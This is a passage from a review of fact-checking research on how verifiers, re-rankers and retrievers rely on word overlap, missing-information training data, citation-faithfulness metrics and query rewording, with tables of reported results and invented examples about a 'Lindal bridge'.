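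But overlap doesn't explain all of these errors. RoBERTa accepted the claim that Jean-Jacques Dessalines was born in 2017 based on a sentence about his defeating a French army. That sentence shares almost nothing with the claim except his name. Even without evidence, BERT treated 36% of the HoVer claims as if it had enough information, compared with under 4% for models trained on FEVER or VitaminC.

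Atanasova and colleagues also found evidence against overlap as the main cause. They paired each claim with the passage that shared the most words with it, chosen from the evidence for other claims. The models correctly rejected 82% to 85% of these passages on FEVER, 79% to 98% on HoVer and 70% to 81% on VitaminC. A model that relied on overlap alone should have done much worse. However, the best match from other claims' evidence is often about something else, so this test probably contained more passages like D than like C.

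To teach the models to notice missing information, the researchers made up to three new training examples from each passage:

1. A shortened version that the other two models had found insufficient, labelled NEI.
2. The full passage plus another sentence from the same article, chosen for its overlap with the claim. This kept its original label.
3. The added sentence alone, labelled NEI.

The third kind directly contradicts the rule that overlap means support. Training on these examples raised macro-F1 on the shortened passages by 6 to 17 points, depending on the model and dataset, but by at most 2.6 points on the ordinary test sets.

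The training also raised the average overlap of passages the models marked insufficient, from 61% to 68% on HoVer and from 63% to 65% on FEVER. The average stayed the same on VitaminC. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that the training reduced a bias towards overlap. The HoVer figures fit that conclusion, but the two-point change on FEVER is small, and averages can't show that overlap caused the earlier errors.

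### Nearly identical passages with different verdicts

Another way to weaken the cue is to train on data where word overlap doesn't help predict the label. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay did this with the VitaminC dataset, presented in *Get Your Vitamin C!* (2021). According to Atanasova and colleagues, the dataset starts from edits that changed a fact in a Wikipedia sentence. Annotators wrote claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. If an edit added or removed a fact, they could also write a claim that one version neither supports nor refutes. They were instructed to avoid using words from the evidence.

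Here is an invented pair of the same kind, for the claim "The Lindal bridge closed before 2020":

| Evidence | Word overlap | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Lindal bridge closed in 2019. | 3/5 = 0.60 | supports |
| The Lindal bridge closed in 2021. | 3/5 = 0.60 | refutes |

No rule based on overlap can get both right, and neither can a model that reads only the claim. The verifier has to compare the years. The symmetric test set for FEVER works similarly, but VitaminC also has about 370,000 training examples.

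Atanasova and colleagues report that VitaminC's creators measured a 10% gain in accuracy on adversarial claims, which are written or altered to fool a verifier. In their own tests, they describe missing information as easiest to detect on VitaminC and suggest that its contrasting pairs are the reason. However, VitaminC's evidence is always a single sentence, so they couldn't test it with whole sentences removed, which was the harder kind of deletion to detect. The results for deleted phrases were nearly the same across datasets. Of the 200 passages that all models accepted, annotators judged 49 insufficient on VitaminC, compared with 51 on FEVER and 55 on HoVer. Each model was also tested on its own dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Contrasting pairs may mainly teach a model to notice a changed fact, and help less when the fact is absent.

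### What a model learns from its NEI examples

Qiu and colleagues tested how the passages paired with NEI claims in training affect what a verifier learns. They group these passages into families:

| Family | Evidence given with an NEI claim | What a model might learn instead of insufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | a fixed or empty "no evidence" marker | NEI means a certain format |
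| Random irrelevant | text about an unrelated claim | NEI means a different subject |
| Position-biased | uninformative sentences from predictable places in a document | NEI means a certain position or source |
| BM25 near-miss | text with high overlap that doesn't settle the claim | nothing as simple, but the overlap can look like support |
| Cited non-rationale | text from a paper cited for the claim, without the part that settles it | nothing as simple, but the source can look like support |
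| Same-document | a sentence from the same document as the real evidence | leftover cues such as length |
| Missing-hop | evidence from several passages with one needed fact removed | nothing as simple, but partial evidence can look complete |

The main experiment used five versions of SciFact, one for each of the first five families. The supported and refuted claims stayed comparable across versions, and only the NEI evidence changed. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives DeBERTa's F1 on the NEI label for four of the five tests.

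| NEI evidence in training | Tested on placeholder | Tested on random irrelevant | Tested on BM25 near-miss | Tested on cited non-rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

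The model trained on placeholders fell from a perfect score to zero when the evidence was a related but insufficient passage. RoBERTa and SciBERT did the same, in five training runs each. This failure did not require high word overlap, since the model also scored zero on random irrelevant passages, which contain only about 9% of the claim's words. It had apparently learned to answer NEI to the placeholder and to choose between "supports" and "refutes" for most real text.

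The third row is better evidence that a model confused relatedness with support, because that model recognised nearly all the off-topic passages but did badly on related ones. However, the related passages share both a subject and many words with the claim, so the experiment can't show which of the two misled the model.

Two annotators checked 250 of the near-miss and cited passages, because a passage selected as insufficient may still settle the claim. They found that 27 did. Of the 223 that were insufficient, 195 counted as hard, and 54 of those belonged to claims kept out of training. DeBERTa gave the following verdicts on these 54.

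| NEI evidence in training | NEI (correct) | "Supports" | "Refutes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 near-miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited non-rationale | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Random irrelevant | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Placeholder | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-biased | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The sample is small, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers is 0% to 6.6% for the placeholder model and 59% to 79% for the near-miss model.

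The model's many false "supports" verdicts are weak evidence that it relied on word overlap. After placeholder training, it gave "supports" an average probability of 54%, "refutes" 45% and NEI 1%. Qiu and colleagues call this high-confidence misclassification, but the model was confident only that the answer wasn't NEI, and it barely preferred "supports" to "refutes". Supported claims outnumber refuted ones by nearly two to one in the test data, and probably in training too, which is enough to explain such a slight preference.

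Length is another possible cue. The hard passages average 217 tokens (words or parts of words), while the same-document passages average 24. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 90% of the same-document passages as NEI, although they come from the same papers as the real evidence. It probably treated them as placeholders because they were short. RoBERTa recognised 53% and SciBERT none, so the cue's effect varies by model.

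Qiu and colleagues also used these passages to make 114 pairs, each with the same claim shown once with sufficient evidence and once without. After position-biased training, SciBERT answered NEI to every insufficient passage but got only 0.6% of the same claims right when the evidence was sufficient. Testing each claim with both kinds of evidence exposes a model that nearly always answers NEI. But the two passages in a pair aren't matched in length, style or level of detail, so a model that gets both right may still have used one of those differences.

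### A language model before and after tuning

The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small LLM from 2024, both untuned and after training on three sets of 831 examples that differed only in their NEI evidence. The middle columns below show F1 on the NEI label, where "hard" is the average for near-miss and cited passages. Recall is the share of the 54 checked cases that the model recognised as NEI.

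| Version | NEI-F1, placeholder | NEI-F1, hard | Recall on the 54 cases | F1 on "refutes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Tuned with placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Tuned with near-miss and cited passages | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Tuned with all five families | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

Tuning with placeholders almost eliminated an ability the untuned model had. This can happen without a large training set, which matters for anyone adapting an LLM to a particular fact-checking dataset.

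The untuned model's NEI recall of 0.963 is misleading, because a program that always answered NEI would have perfect recall. The model answered NEI for 45% of the ordinary test pairs, although only 35% had that label, and "refutes" for 9%, although 23% had that label. After tuning with all five families, its recall fell to 0.856, but its verdicts closely matched the true proportions, so it performed better overall. The paired test results support this. The untuned model got both sides right for 54% of claims, the placeholder-tuned model for 13%, and the models tuned on the two mixtures for 65%.

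Mixed training helped DeBERTa too, but only if the mixture included related passages. Its recall on the 54 cases was 18% after training on the three easy families, 77% after training on the two hard ones and 92% after training on all five. The 92% may partly reflect a larger training set, because adding the easy families didn't improve Qwen's results on the hard passages when the number of examples was fixed. Even after training on all five families, DeBERTa did worse on the hard tests, with an NEI-F1 of about 0.80, compared with 0.90 on the easy ones.

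These findings come mainly from one dataset of scientific claims. Smaller experiments on FEVER and HoVer also found a fall from 1.000 to zero, but nobody checked the insufficient passages in those experiments by hand. Qiu and colleagues wanted to tune Llama 3.1 8B as well, but rejected it because its NEI-F1 changed by up to 0.22 when the labels appeared in a different order. It is unknown whether much larger LLMs would lose the ability in the same way.

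### "Supports" verdicts that the cited text doesn't justify

A verifier can also give the correct verdict and cite the wrong text for it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, describe a claim that a system correctly marked as supported while citing a passage with a different date. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a success. They propose a second measure, the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP):

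$$\text{WSP}=\frac{\text{"supports" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim}}{\text{all "supports" verdicts}}$$

An NLI model decides whether the cited text entails the claim. If a system gives ten "supports" verdicts and the cited text entails the claim in six of them, its WSP is 0.6. A verdict without usable cited text counts as a failure.

The failures that WSP should catch include citing text that merely shares names or other important words with the claim, and piecing together passages that each match only part of it. Suppose a system cites passage C along with "The Lindal bridge closed for a day in 1987." Together they contain all five content words of the Lindal claim, and each part of the claim seems to have some support, but neither passage reports a closure in 2019.

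Dey and Collomosse try to prevent such errors with a method called SIFT (Structured Inference with Facet-level Tracing):

1. The LLM divides the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, leaving out any that don't apply.
2. For each part, it copies text from the evidence that supports or contradicts that part.
3. It combines the results into a preliminary verdict.
4. It checks whether any of the evidence supports or contradicts the claim as a whole, and revises the verdict if necessary.

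They compared SIFT with directly asking for a verdict and a quotation, and with a simpler version that stops after step 3. The table shows accuracy and WSP on 1,000 FEVER claims. Accuracy counts "refutes" and NEI as a single answer.

| Model | Direct question | Steps 1–3 only | SIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% / 68.7% | 64.6% / 56.1% | 84.5% / 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% / 47.8% | 69.0% / 59.5% | 74.7% / 62.7% |
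| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% / 49.7% | 61.1% / 50.5% | 78.7% / 59.3% |

Checking the parts separately made the results much worse, because "closed" or "in 2019" means little without the rest of the claim. Step 4 recovered some of the loss. SIFT had the best WSP for every model but was 4 to 10 points less accurate than the direct question. On SciFact, SIFT improved both WSP and accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's accuracy fell by 11 points. A system can raise its WSP by answering "supports" only in the safest cases, so WSP, like the HEUR score, is misleading without the accuracies behind it.

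WSP also makes the problem look worse than it is. Dey and Collomosse compared it with human labels on FEVER and SciFact, where the evidence was always the gold sentence. When WSP accepted a "supports" verdict, the verdict was correct about 98% of the time. But with the direct question, 88% of the "supports" verdicts were correct and WSP accepted only 58.5% of those, so roughly three quarters of the verdicts it rejected were also correct. Some of these may have quoted too little of the gold sentence, which would be a real fault, but others must be mistakes by the NLI model. So Llama 3.1 8B's WSP of 30% on DP, a dataset with several retrieved passages per claim, doesn't mean that 70% of its "supports" verdicts were unjustified. Dey and Collomosse recommend using WSP to compare systems under the same scorer, which is safer.

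The scorer could also mistake word overlap for support, since it belongs to the same class of models that failed on HANS. Its 98% precision suggests this isn't a serious problem with clean, single-sentence evidence. A second scorer, MiniCheck, ranked the systems similarly (a correlation of 0.89), but it was trained for much the same task and might make the same mistake. Neither scorer has been compared with human labels on the datasets that use several retrieved passages, where patchwork errors are most likely.

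### Overlap as a score for evidence

Researchers can make the verifier's mistake themselves when they evaluate a system that writes its own evidence. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the generated text and the gold evidence, though not necessarily without gaps. If the sequence has L words and the texts have m and n, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

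Take passage B as the gold evidence: "In 2019 the council shut the Lindal crossing to traffic once engineers had examined it."

| Generated evidence | ROUGE-L | Faithful to B? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The council closed the Lindal bridge in 2019 following an inspection. | 8/26 = 0.31 | yes |
| In 2019 the council opened the Lindal crossing to traffic once engineers had examined it. | 28/30 = 0.93 | no |

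The second sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, but it scores three times as high as the accurate paraphrase.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, warn against ranking systems by overlap for this reason. They asked LLMs for a verdict and a passage of evidence on each of 1,752 health claims. A fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B had the highest macro-F1 for verdicts (0.483) but the lowest ROUGE-L (0.053). The highest ROUGE-L (0.099) came from a run of Qwen3.5-2B with a macro-F1 of only 0.345. These figures show that overlap is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a system can reach the right verdict and still write bad evidence. Deka and Singh use overlap only to check for obvious faults, such as copied or empty evidence.

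Replacing overlap with an NLI model doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on which model is used. Deka and Singh used four NLI models to judge whether the gold evidence entailed the generated evidence, and the share judged to be entailed ranged from 7.6% to 67.2%. Human ratings were also uncertain, as two biotechnology students who rated 100 outputs agreed only modestly on whether the evidence had support (Cohen's kappa of 0.39).

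## Word overlap in finding and ranking evidence

Word overlap is a poor measure of support, but it is a reasonable way to search. BM25 relies entirely on shared words to find passages about a claim, and users don't expect it to match "shut" with "closed". Dense retrievers and re-rankers need far more computing time, but people use them because they expect these models to recognise the same content in different words. If shared words lead such a model to rank a passage above one that settles the claim, the model is using a shortcut.

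### What exact matching is good for

Dense retrieval isn't always better than word matching. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), dense models often miss rare names and serial numbers, because compressing a passage into one vector preserves its general subject but loses such details. A dense search for the Lindal bridge might return passages about closures of other bridges. On AVeriTeC's web pages, plain word matching found more gold documents than the dense system Usmanova and colleagues tested.

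The advantage of dense retrieval also varies by collection. In *RARE* (2026), a dense retriever from OpenAI beat BM25 by 28.2 percentage points on general Wikipedia text, but by only 12.1 on legal documents and 7.8 on financial ones. Passages within the legal and financial collections are more alike, which may make them harder to tell apart by meaning, but other differences between the collections could also explain the results.

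Word matching does badly when a claim depends on several facts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", which requires three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Each shares one content word with the claim, a Jaccard overlap of 1/6, or 0.17. A useless passage such as "The founder of Acme was born in 1950" has an overlap of 3/5, or 0.60. A follow-up search for "Alder" could find the third passage. But if the system reranks all its passages against the original claim after each search, a newly found passage can displace one that it needs.

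### Six re-rankers compared with BM25

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether re-rankers improve on BM25 enough to justify the extra computation. They evaluated Cohere's commercial re-ranker, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and three open models (BGE and two from Jina). BM25 scored one dataset in half a minute on a laptop, while GPT-4o took over two hours through a cloud service.

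Each re-ranker ordered the passages for every query in three datasets:

- NQ has 3,759 questions typed into a search engine, with an average of 16 passages from a Wikipedia page for each.
- LitQA2 has 124 biomedical questions, with an average of 145 paragraphs from a scientific paper for each.
- DRUID has 875 claims that fact-checkers had examined, with two to five web passages for each. A passage is gold if annotators judged that it supports or refutes the claim.

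One DRUID claim is that WikiLeaks published a first list of black-money holders in Swiss banks. A gold passage states that WikiLeaks never published such a list. A non-gold passage is little more than the name of an attached file, "List of Black Money Holders from Wiki".

The main measure is precision at rank 1 (P@1), the share of queries for which the re-ranker puts a gold passage first. Hagström and colleagues then calculated it again with BM25's scores in place of the gold labels, to see how closely each re-ranker followed BM25. They report the difference:

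$$\Delta P@1=P@1_{\text{gold}}-P@1_{\text{BM25}}$$

The table shows P@1 against the gold labels, with the difference in brackets. A negative difference means the re-ranker agreed more with BM25 than with the annotators.

| Re-ranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID, standard prompt | DRUID, adapted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere | 0.65 (+0.13) | 0.76 (+0.08) | 0.68 (−0.21) | 0.69 (−0.18) |
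| BGE | 0.68 (+0.17) | 0.78 (+0.10) | 0.73 (−0.15) | 0.77 (−0.06) |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 (+0.08) | 0.61 (+0.03) | 0.69 (−0.20) | 0.72 (−0.17) |
| Jina base | 0.68 (+0.15) | 0.65 (+0.06) | 0.65 (−0.20) | 0.72 (−0.14) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 (+0.37) | 0.51 (+0.10) | 0.72 (−0.10) | 0.79 (−0.02) |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 (+0.40) | 0.50 (+0.10) | 0.73 (−0.10) | 0.83 (+0.05) |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

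On DRUID, all six re-rankers agreed more with BM25 than with the gold labels under the standard prompt. The best re-ranker beat BM25 by only seven points, compared with 39 on NQ. The re-rankers were not just imitating BM25, because an exact copy would score 0.66 against the gold labels and 1 against BM25, a difference of −0.34. The GPT-4o models did badly on LitQA2, probably because they could rank only 20 passages at a time.

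The standard prompt supplied only the claim as a search query, while the adapted prompt named the person who had made the claim and asked whether it was accurate. With the adapted prompt, GPT-4o's P@1 on DRUID rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and it was the only re-ranker that agreed more with the gold labels than with BM25. Some of its earlier errors therefore came from the prompt. Passage C about the Lindal bridge is relevant to the claim, and a model ranking by relevance could reasonably put it first, but DRUID's gold label requires a passage that settles the claim. The adapted prompt improved Cohere's re-ranker by only one point.

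DRUID was also unusually hard for this kind of test. Its passages were selected with the Cohere re-ranker, so even the non-gold ones had already received high scores. The results therefore don't show how often re-rankers fail on ordinary search results.

### When the gold passage uses different words

To find out where the re-rankers went wrong, Hagström and colleagues measured how much the wording of a claim favours its gold passages. For a claim q and a similarity measure S,

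$$D_S=\max_{\text{gold }p}S(q,p)-\max_{\text{non-gold }p}S(q,p)$$

D is the similarity of the closest gold passage minus that of the closest non-gold passage. Suppose a search for the Lindal claim returns only B, which supports it, and C, which doesn't settle it. With Jaccard overlap as the similarity measure,

$$D=\frac{2}{11}-\frac{4}{6}\approx-0.48$$

A negative value means that ranking by overlap would put a non-gold passage first. If the search also returned A, which is gold because it refutes the claim, D would rise to 5/9 − 4/6, or −0.11. This rise would not mean that B had become easier to find, because D depends only on the most similar gold passage.

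The main analysis used BM25 scores for S and split the claims at D = −0.5, a threshold that isn't comparable with the Jaccard values above. The table gives P@1 on DRUID with the standard prompt. The figures for agreement with BM25 are calculated from the reported differences.

| Re-ranker | D below −0.5: gold | D below −0.5: BM25 | D of −0.5 or more: gold | D of −0.5 or more: BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
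| Cohere | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| BGE | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Jina turbo | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Jina base | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

BM25 scores zero against the gold labels in the first group by construction, and the six re-rankers scored only 0.10 to 0.34. About half of DRUID's passages are gold, so picking one at random would probably have worked better, unless gold passages are much rarer in this group. These scores suggest that the re-rankers consistently preferred the wrong passages, much like the models that scored near zero on HANS. The group contains 20% of the claims, and on the other 80% most of the re-rankers did about as well as BM25.

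BGE showed the same pattern on the other datasets. Its P@1 rose from 0.31 at low D to 0.85 at higher D on NQ, and from 0.47 to 0.92 on LitQA2. Hagström and colleagues suggest that LitQA2 was easier because its gold passages resemble the questions more. But 31% of its questions have a D below −0.5, compared with 20% of DRUID's claims, so that resemblance can't fully explain the difference.

A low D also does not prove that missing words caused an error. When Hagström and colleagues read some of these examples, they found many gold passages that were hard to understand without the rest of the page. A passage that refers to a person only as "he" has low overlap with the claim and is also hard to connect to it. Adding page titles raised Cohere's P@1 on NQ from 0.65 to 0.77, so missing context matters. On DRUID, where many titles were missing or wrong, the same change added only three points.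 A clearer test would change a passage's wording but keep its content the same.

### Paired documents

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, ran tests of this kind on dense retrievers. They started with Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as links between two names, such as a person and a place. A template turned each fact into a question containing the first name, with the second as its answer. For each test they made 250 questions, each with a pair of documents that differed in one property. In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer:

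- Literal match: one document used the same form of a name as the question, such as "Seyhun", and the other used a variant, such as "Houshang Seyhoun".
- Brevity: one document contained only the sentence with the answer, and the other added the rest of the article.
- Position: the answer came at the beginning of one document and later in the other.
- Repetition: both documents had two extra sentences, but only one document's extra sentences repeated the name from the question.

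Fayyaz and colleagues found that six dense retrievers tended to score a document higher if it matched the query's wording literally, was shorter, gave the answer earlier or repeated the name. They summarise each preference as a paired t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above about 1.97 is statistically significant. For literal matches to short names, the values were 14.4 for Contriever (after training on search data) and 16.6 for Dragon+.

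A large t-statistic can come from a small but consistent difference. Dividing the t-statistic by √250 gives the average difference measured in standard deviations, which is 0.91 for Contriever and 1.05 for Dragon+. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, Contriever scored the matching name higher in about 82% of pairs and Dragon+ in about 85%. This is a substantial effect, but scoring the matching name higher is not always a mistake, since a different name often means a different person.

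BM25 also favours brevity and repetition, by design. It ignores position, however, so that preference is specific to the dense models.

A fifth test compared documents with and without the answer. The two Dragon models clearly scored documents with the answer higher, while a version of Contriever not trained on search data scored them lower. Even for the better models, the presence of the answer often had a less significant effect on the score than brevity, position or literal matching.

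The last test combined several preferences. One document was short and repeated the name but didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. The table shows how often each retriever scored the second document higher.

| Retriever | Pairs in which the document with the answer won |
| --- | --- |
| Contriever, RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever trained on search data, Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% |
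| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERT v2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Even ReasonIR-8B, a larger model built for searches that need reasoning, ranked the right document higher in only 20 of 250 pairs. These errors also affect answers based on the retrieved documents. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the answer, but with the document the retrievers ranked higher, it did about as badly as with no document.

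The combined test is deliberately extreme, because most of the text around the answer is about something else. A retriever that scores a passage by its overall subject will reject such a document even if it ignores shared words. The figures show that several preferences can together outweigh the answer. They don't show how often this happens in real searches, or how much of the effect comes from literal matching.

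### Embedding models from 2025 and 2026

The retrievers in the first five tests are small by current standards. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that newer embedding models still have difficulty distinguishing texts that share most of their words. However, some evidence suggests that better models depend less on overlap.

*What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested search systems on classical Arabic poetry, using queries with added explanations. BM25 was the only system whose results depended more on changes in shared words than on changes in similarity of meaning. On one of the two datasets, more capable dense models tended to depend less on word overlap (rank correlation −0.73). The evidence is weak because it comes from nine models and the second dataset showed no such relationship.

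Newer retrievers can also favour words that aren't in the query at all. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers, including two from the Qwen3-Embedding family, on questions such as who George Washington's sibling was. They first measured how strongly each model expected the usual answer, $o^+$, over an alternative, $o^-$:

$$x=\log p(o^+\mid u)-\log p(o^-\mid u)$$

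Here u is a prompt that contains the question's subject and relation but neither answer. If a model assigns probabilities for the capital of Brazil of 0.20 to "Brasília" and 0.02 to "Lima", x is ln 10, or about 2.3.

In one test, the retriever scored two sentences that differed only in the answer, such as "The capital of Brazil is Brasília" and "The capital of Brazil is Lima". In a harder test, the sentence with the expected answer described a different relation, so only the other sentence addressed the question. In both tests, the more strongly a model expected an answer, the more its scores favoured the sentence containing it.

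| Retriever | Correlation, same relation | Correlation, wrong relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPR (2020) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The highest correlation, squared, is 0.27, so a model's expectations account for at most about a quarter of the variation in its scores. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as models learn more facts. The Qwen3 results do little to support this, because the larger model had a lower correlation in the first test and almost the same one in the second. The tests also used short template sentences and included only questions for which the model already favoured the usual answer.

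The bias matters most for fact-checkers that turn a claim into questions before searching. If a fact has recently changed, a retriever biased toward the old answer may rank outdated passages above current ones. This resembles a verifier answering from stored facts, except that the error occurs before the verifier receives any evidence.

### Rewriting the claim before searching

A system can search with different wording when a claim's original wording makes evidence hard to find. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SUCEA*, tried this on 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that players wrote to deceive one another in a game. Many of these claims leave out names or replace distinctive words. One calls *Sons and Lovers* "the third novel by the author" without naming D. H. Lawrence, while the gold passage names Lawrence but not the book.

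SUCEA works as follows:

1. An LLM splits the claim into parts and makes each understandable by itself.
2. A retriever searches for each part.
3. The LLM rewrites the part using the passages found, for example by adding Lawrence's name.
4. The retriever searches again with the new version.
5. The LLM selects the best passages from the results and gives a verdict on the original claim.

The table shows how often at least one gold passage appeared among the first three or ten results. TF-IDF is a word-matching method similar to BM25.

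| Search | TF-IDF, top 3 | TF-IDF, top 10 | Contriever, top 3 | Contriever, top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original claim | 11.0% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 47.5% |
| SUCEA with Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5% | 34.5% | 40.5% | 51.0% |
| SUCEA with GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 33.5% | 39.5% | 54.0% |

The whole procedure helped, but rewriting accounts for only part of the gain. Without steps 3 and 4, the top-10 result fell by 6.0 to 7.5 points for TF-IDF and by 1.0 to 1.5 for Contriever, which is only two or three claims in a sample of 200. Much of the improvement in the top three may come from step 5, in which an LLM re-ranks the results of several searches.

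The LLM also needs the retrieved passages to guide its rewriting. When it rewrote the claims without them, TF-IDF found gold passages for 25.0% to 26.5% of claims, slightly fewer than with the original claims (26.0% to 28.5%). A paraphrase helps a word-matching search only if it uses the same words as the evidence.

The gains were smaller on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims not written to deceive. The share of claims with gold evidence in the top ten rose from 10.9% to about 14% for TF-IDF and from 11.7% to about 16% for Contriever.

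With TF-IDF and Llama, SUCEA raised verdict accuracy on FoolMeTwice from 61.5% to 69.0%. Gold evidence appeared in the top ten results for only 34.5% of claims, so the models must have reached many correct verdicts without it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes answered from stored knowledge.

Rewriting can also change what a claim means. Critics objected that the novel *Sister Carrie* never mentioned God's name, and a player turned this into a claim that they had criticised it for "taking the Lord's title in vain". SUCEA's instructions to the LLM include correcting factual errors, so it may change this claim back to the critics' actual objection. The result is a good search query but a different claim, so the verdict must be on the original. Liu and colleagues also found invented information in 6% of 50 rewritten claims.

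Another approach is to rewrite the evidence. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, took source-linked sentences from 13,106 PolitiFact articles and had LLMs rewrite each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. They then searched the collection with BM25, using each article's claim as the query. Mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant sentence) rose from 0.43 with the original sentences to between 0.46 and 0.59 with the rewritten ones, depending on the LLM.

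When the LLMs chose and wrote the evidence sentences themselves, the score rose to between 0.78 and 0.88. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the benefit, because the LLMs were given the article's claim and could repeat its words. A new claim on the same subject might use other words and be harder to match.

### Whether a claim's wording decides which side appears

Rewording a claim can also change which evidence ranks first. The second claim below means the same as the first if the crossing and the bridge are the same structure.

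| Passage | "The Lindal bridge closed in 2019 after an inspection" | "The Lindal crossing shut in 2019 after an examination" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, refutes | 5/9 = 0.56 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| B, supports | 2/11 = 0.18 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| C, not enough information | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The refuting passage has a much higher overlap than the supporting one with the first wording, but a lower overlap with the second. Overlap favours passages that use the claim's vocabulary, whether they support or refute it. But if people who believe a claim describe the subject in different words from those who reject it, a search using one side's words will tend to find that side's passages.

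Several studies of contested topics have found such a tendency. In *Beyond Relevance* (2024), when a user wanted evidence against something, the first result supported it 58.5% of the time. That is only slightly above the 50% expected if both sides were equally common and the retriever did not distinguish between them. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) tested retrievers on about 3,200 contentious questions and found that retrievers tend to favour the perspective expressed in the query. Even the best combination of retriever and collection found passages for every perspective on only about 40% of the questions.

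*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) used pairs of queries about the same news story, one framed from the left and one from the right. On every retriever, each query returned articles closer to its own political side. The comparison included only pairs in which both queries had found coverage of the intended story, so a failure to find it can't explain the difference. A similar gap appeared for real questions from Reddit, although liberal and conservative users may also have asked about different subjects.

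For fact-checking, the most direct evidence comes from Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*. They used HerO, which, like its successor HerO 2, searches with imaginary fact-checking articles. For each of 500 AVeriTeC claims, they had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or were neutral. They then ran the rest of the system separately on each version.

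The documents found with supporting and refuting articles had a Jaccard overlap of 0.42, and those found with refuting and neutral articles had an overlap of 0.56. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the documents as unique to each version. But if the sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.42 means that they share 59% of their documents, and 0.56 means 72%. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since an LLM can write a different article each time. The study did not measure whether the documents agreed with the article used to find them.

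The distribution of verdicts changed little. Compared with HerO's usual prompt, supporting articles raised the share of "supports" verdicts by 4 percentage points, or 20 claims, and lowered the share of "refutes" verdicts by the same amount. Refuting and neutral articles changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 percentage points. But changes to individual claims can cancel out in these totals. One false claim, about the politician Matt Gaetz and a hospice fraud case, got three different verdicts across the four versions.

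The LLM also refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to write a refuting article for only two. A system that searches with such articles may therefore search more thoroughly for evidence against controversial claims than for evidence supporting them.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested LLMs that write their own search queries. The documents for the right and wrong answers used separate vocabularies. Suggesting the wrong answer before the search lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points, though the effect varied widely between models. The search engine ranked documents by the same words that distinguished the two sides, so an agent that repeated words from the suggestion would find more documents supporting that answer even if it didn't favor it. Telling agents to look for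 opposing evidence or to read documents on both sides didn't reliably fix the problem, because agents that opened more opposing documents didn't necessarily answer more accurately.

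## Style and source labels in weighing evidence

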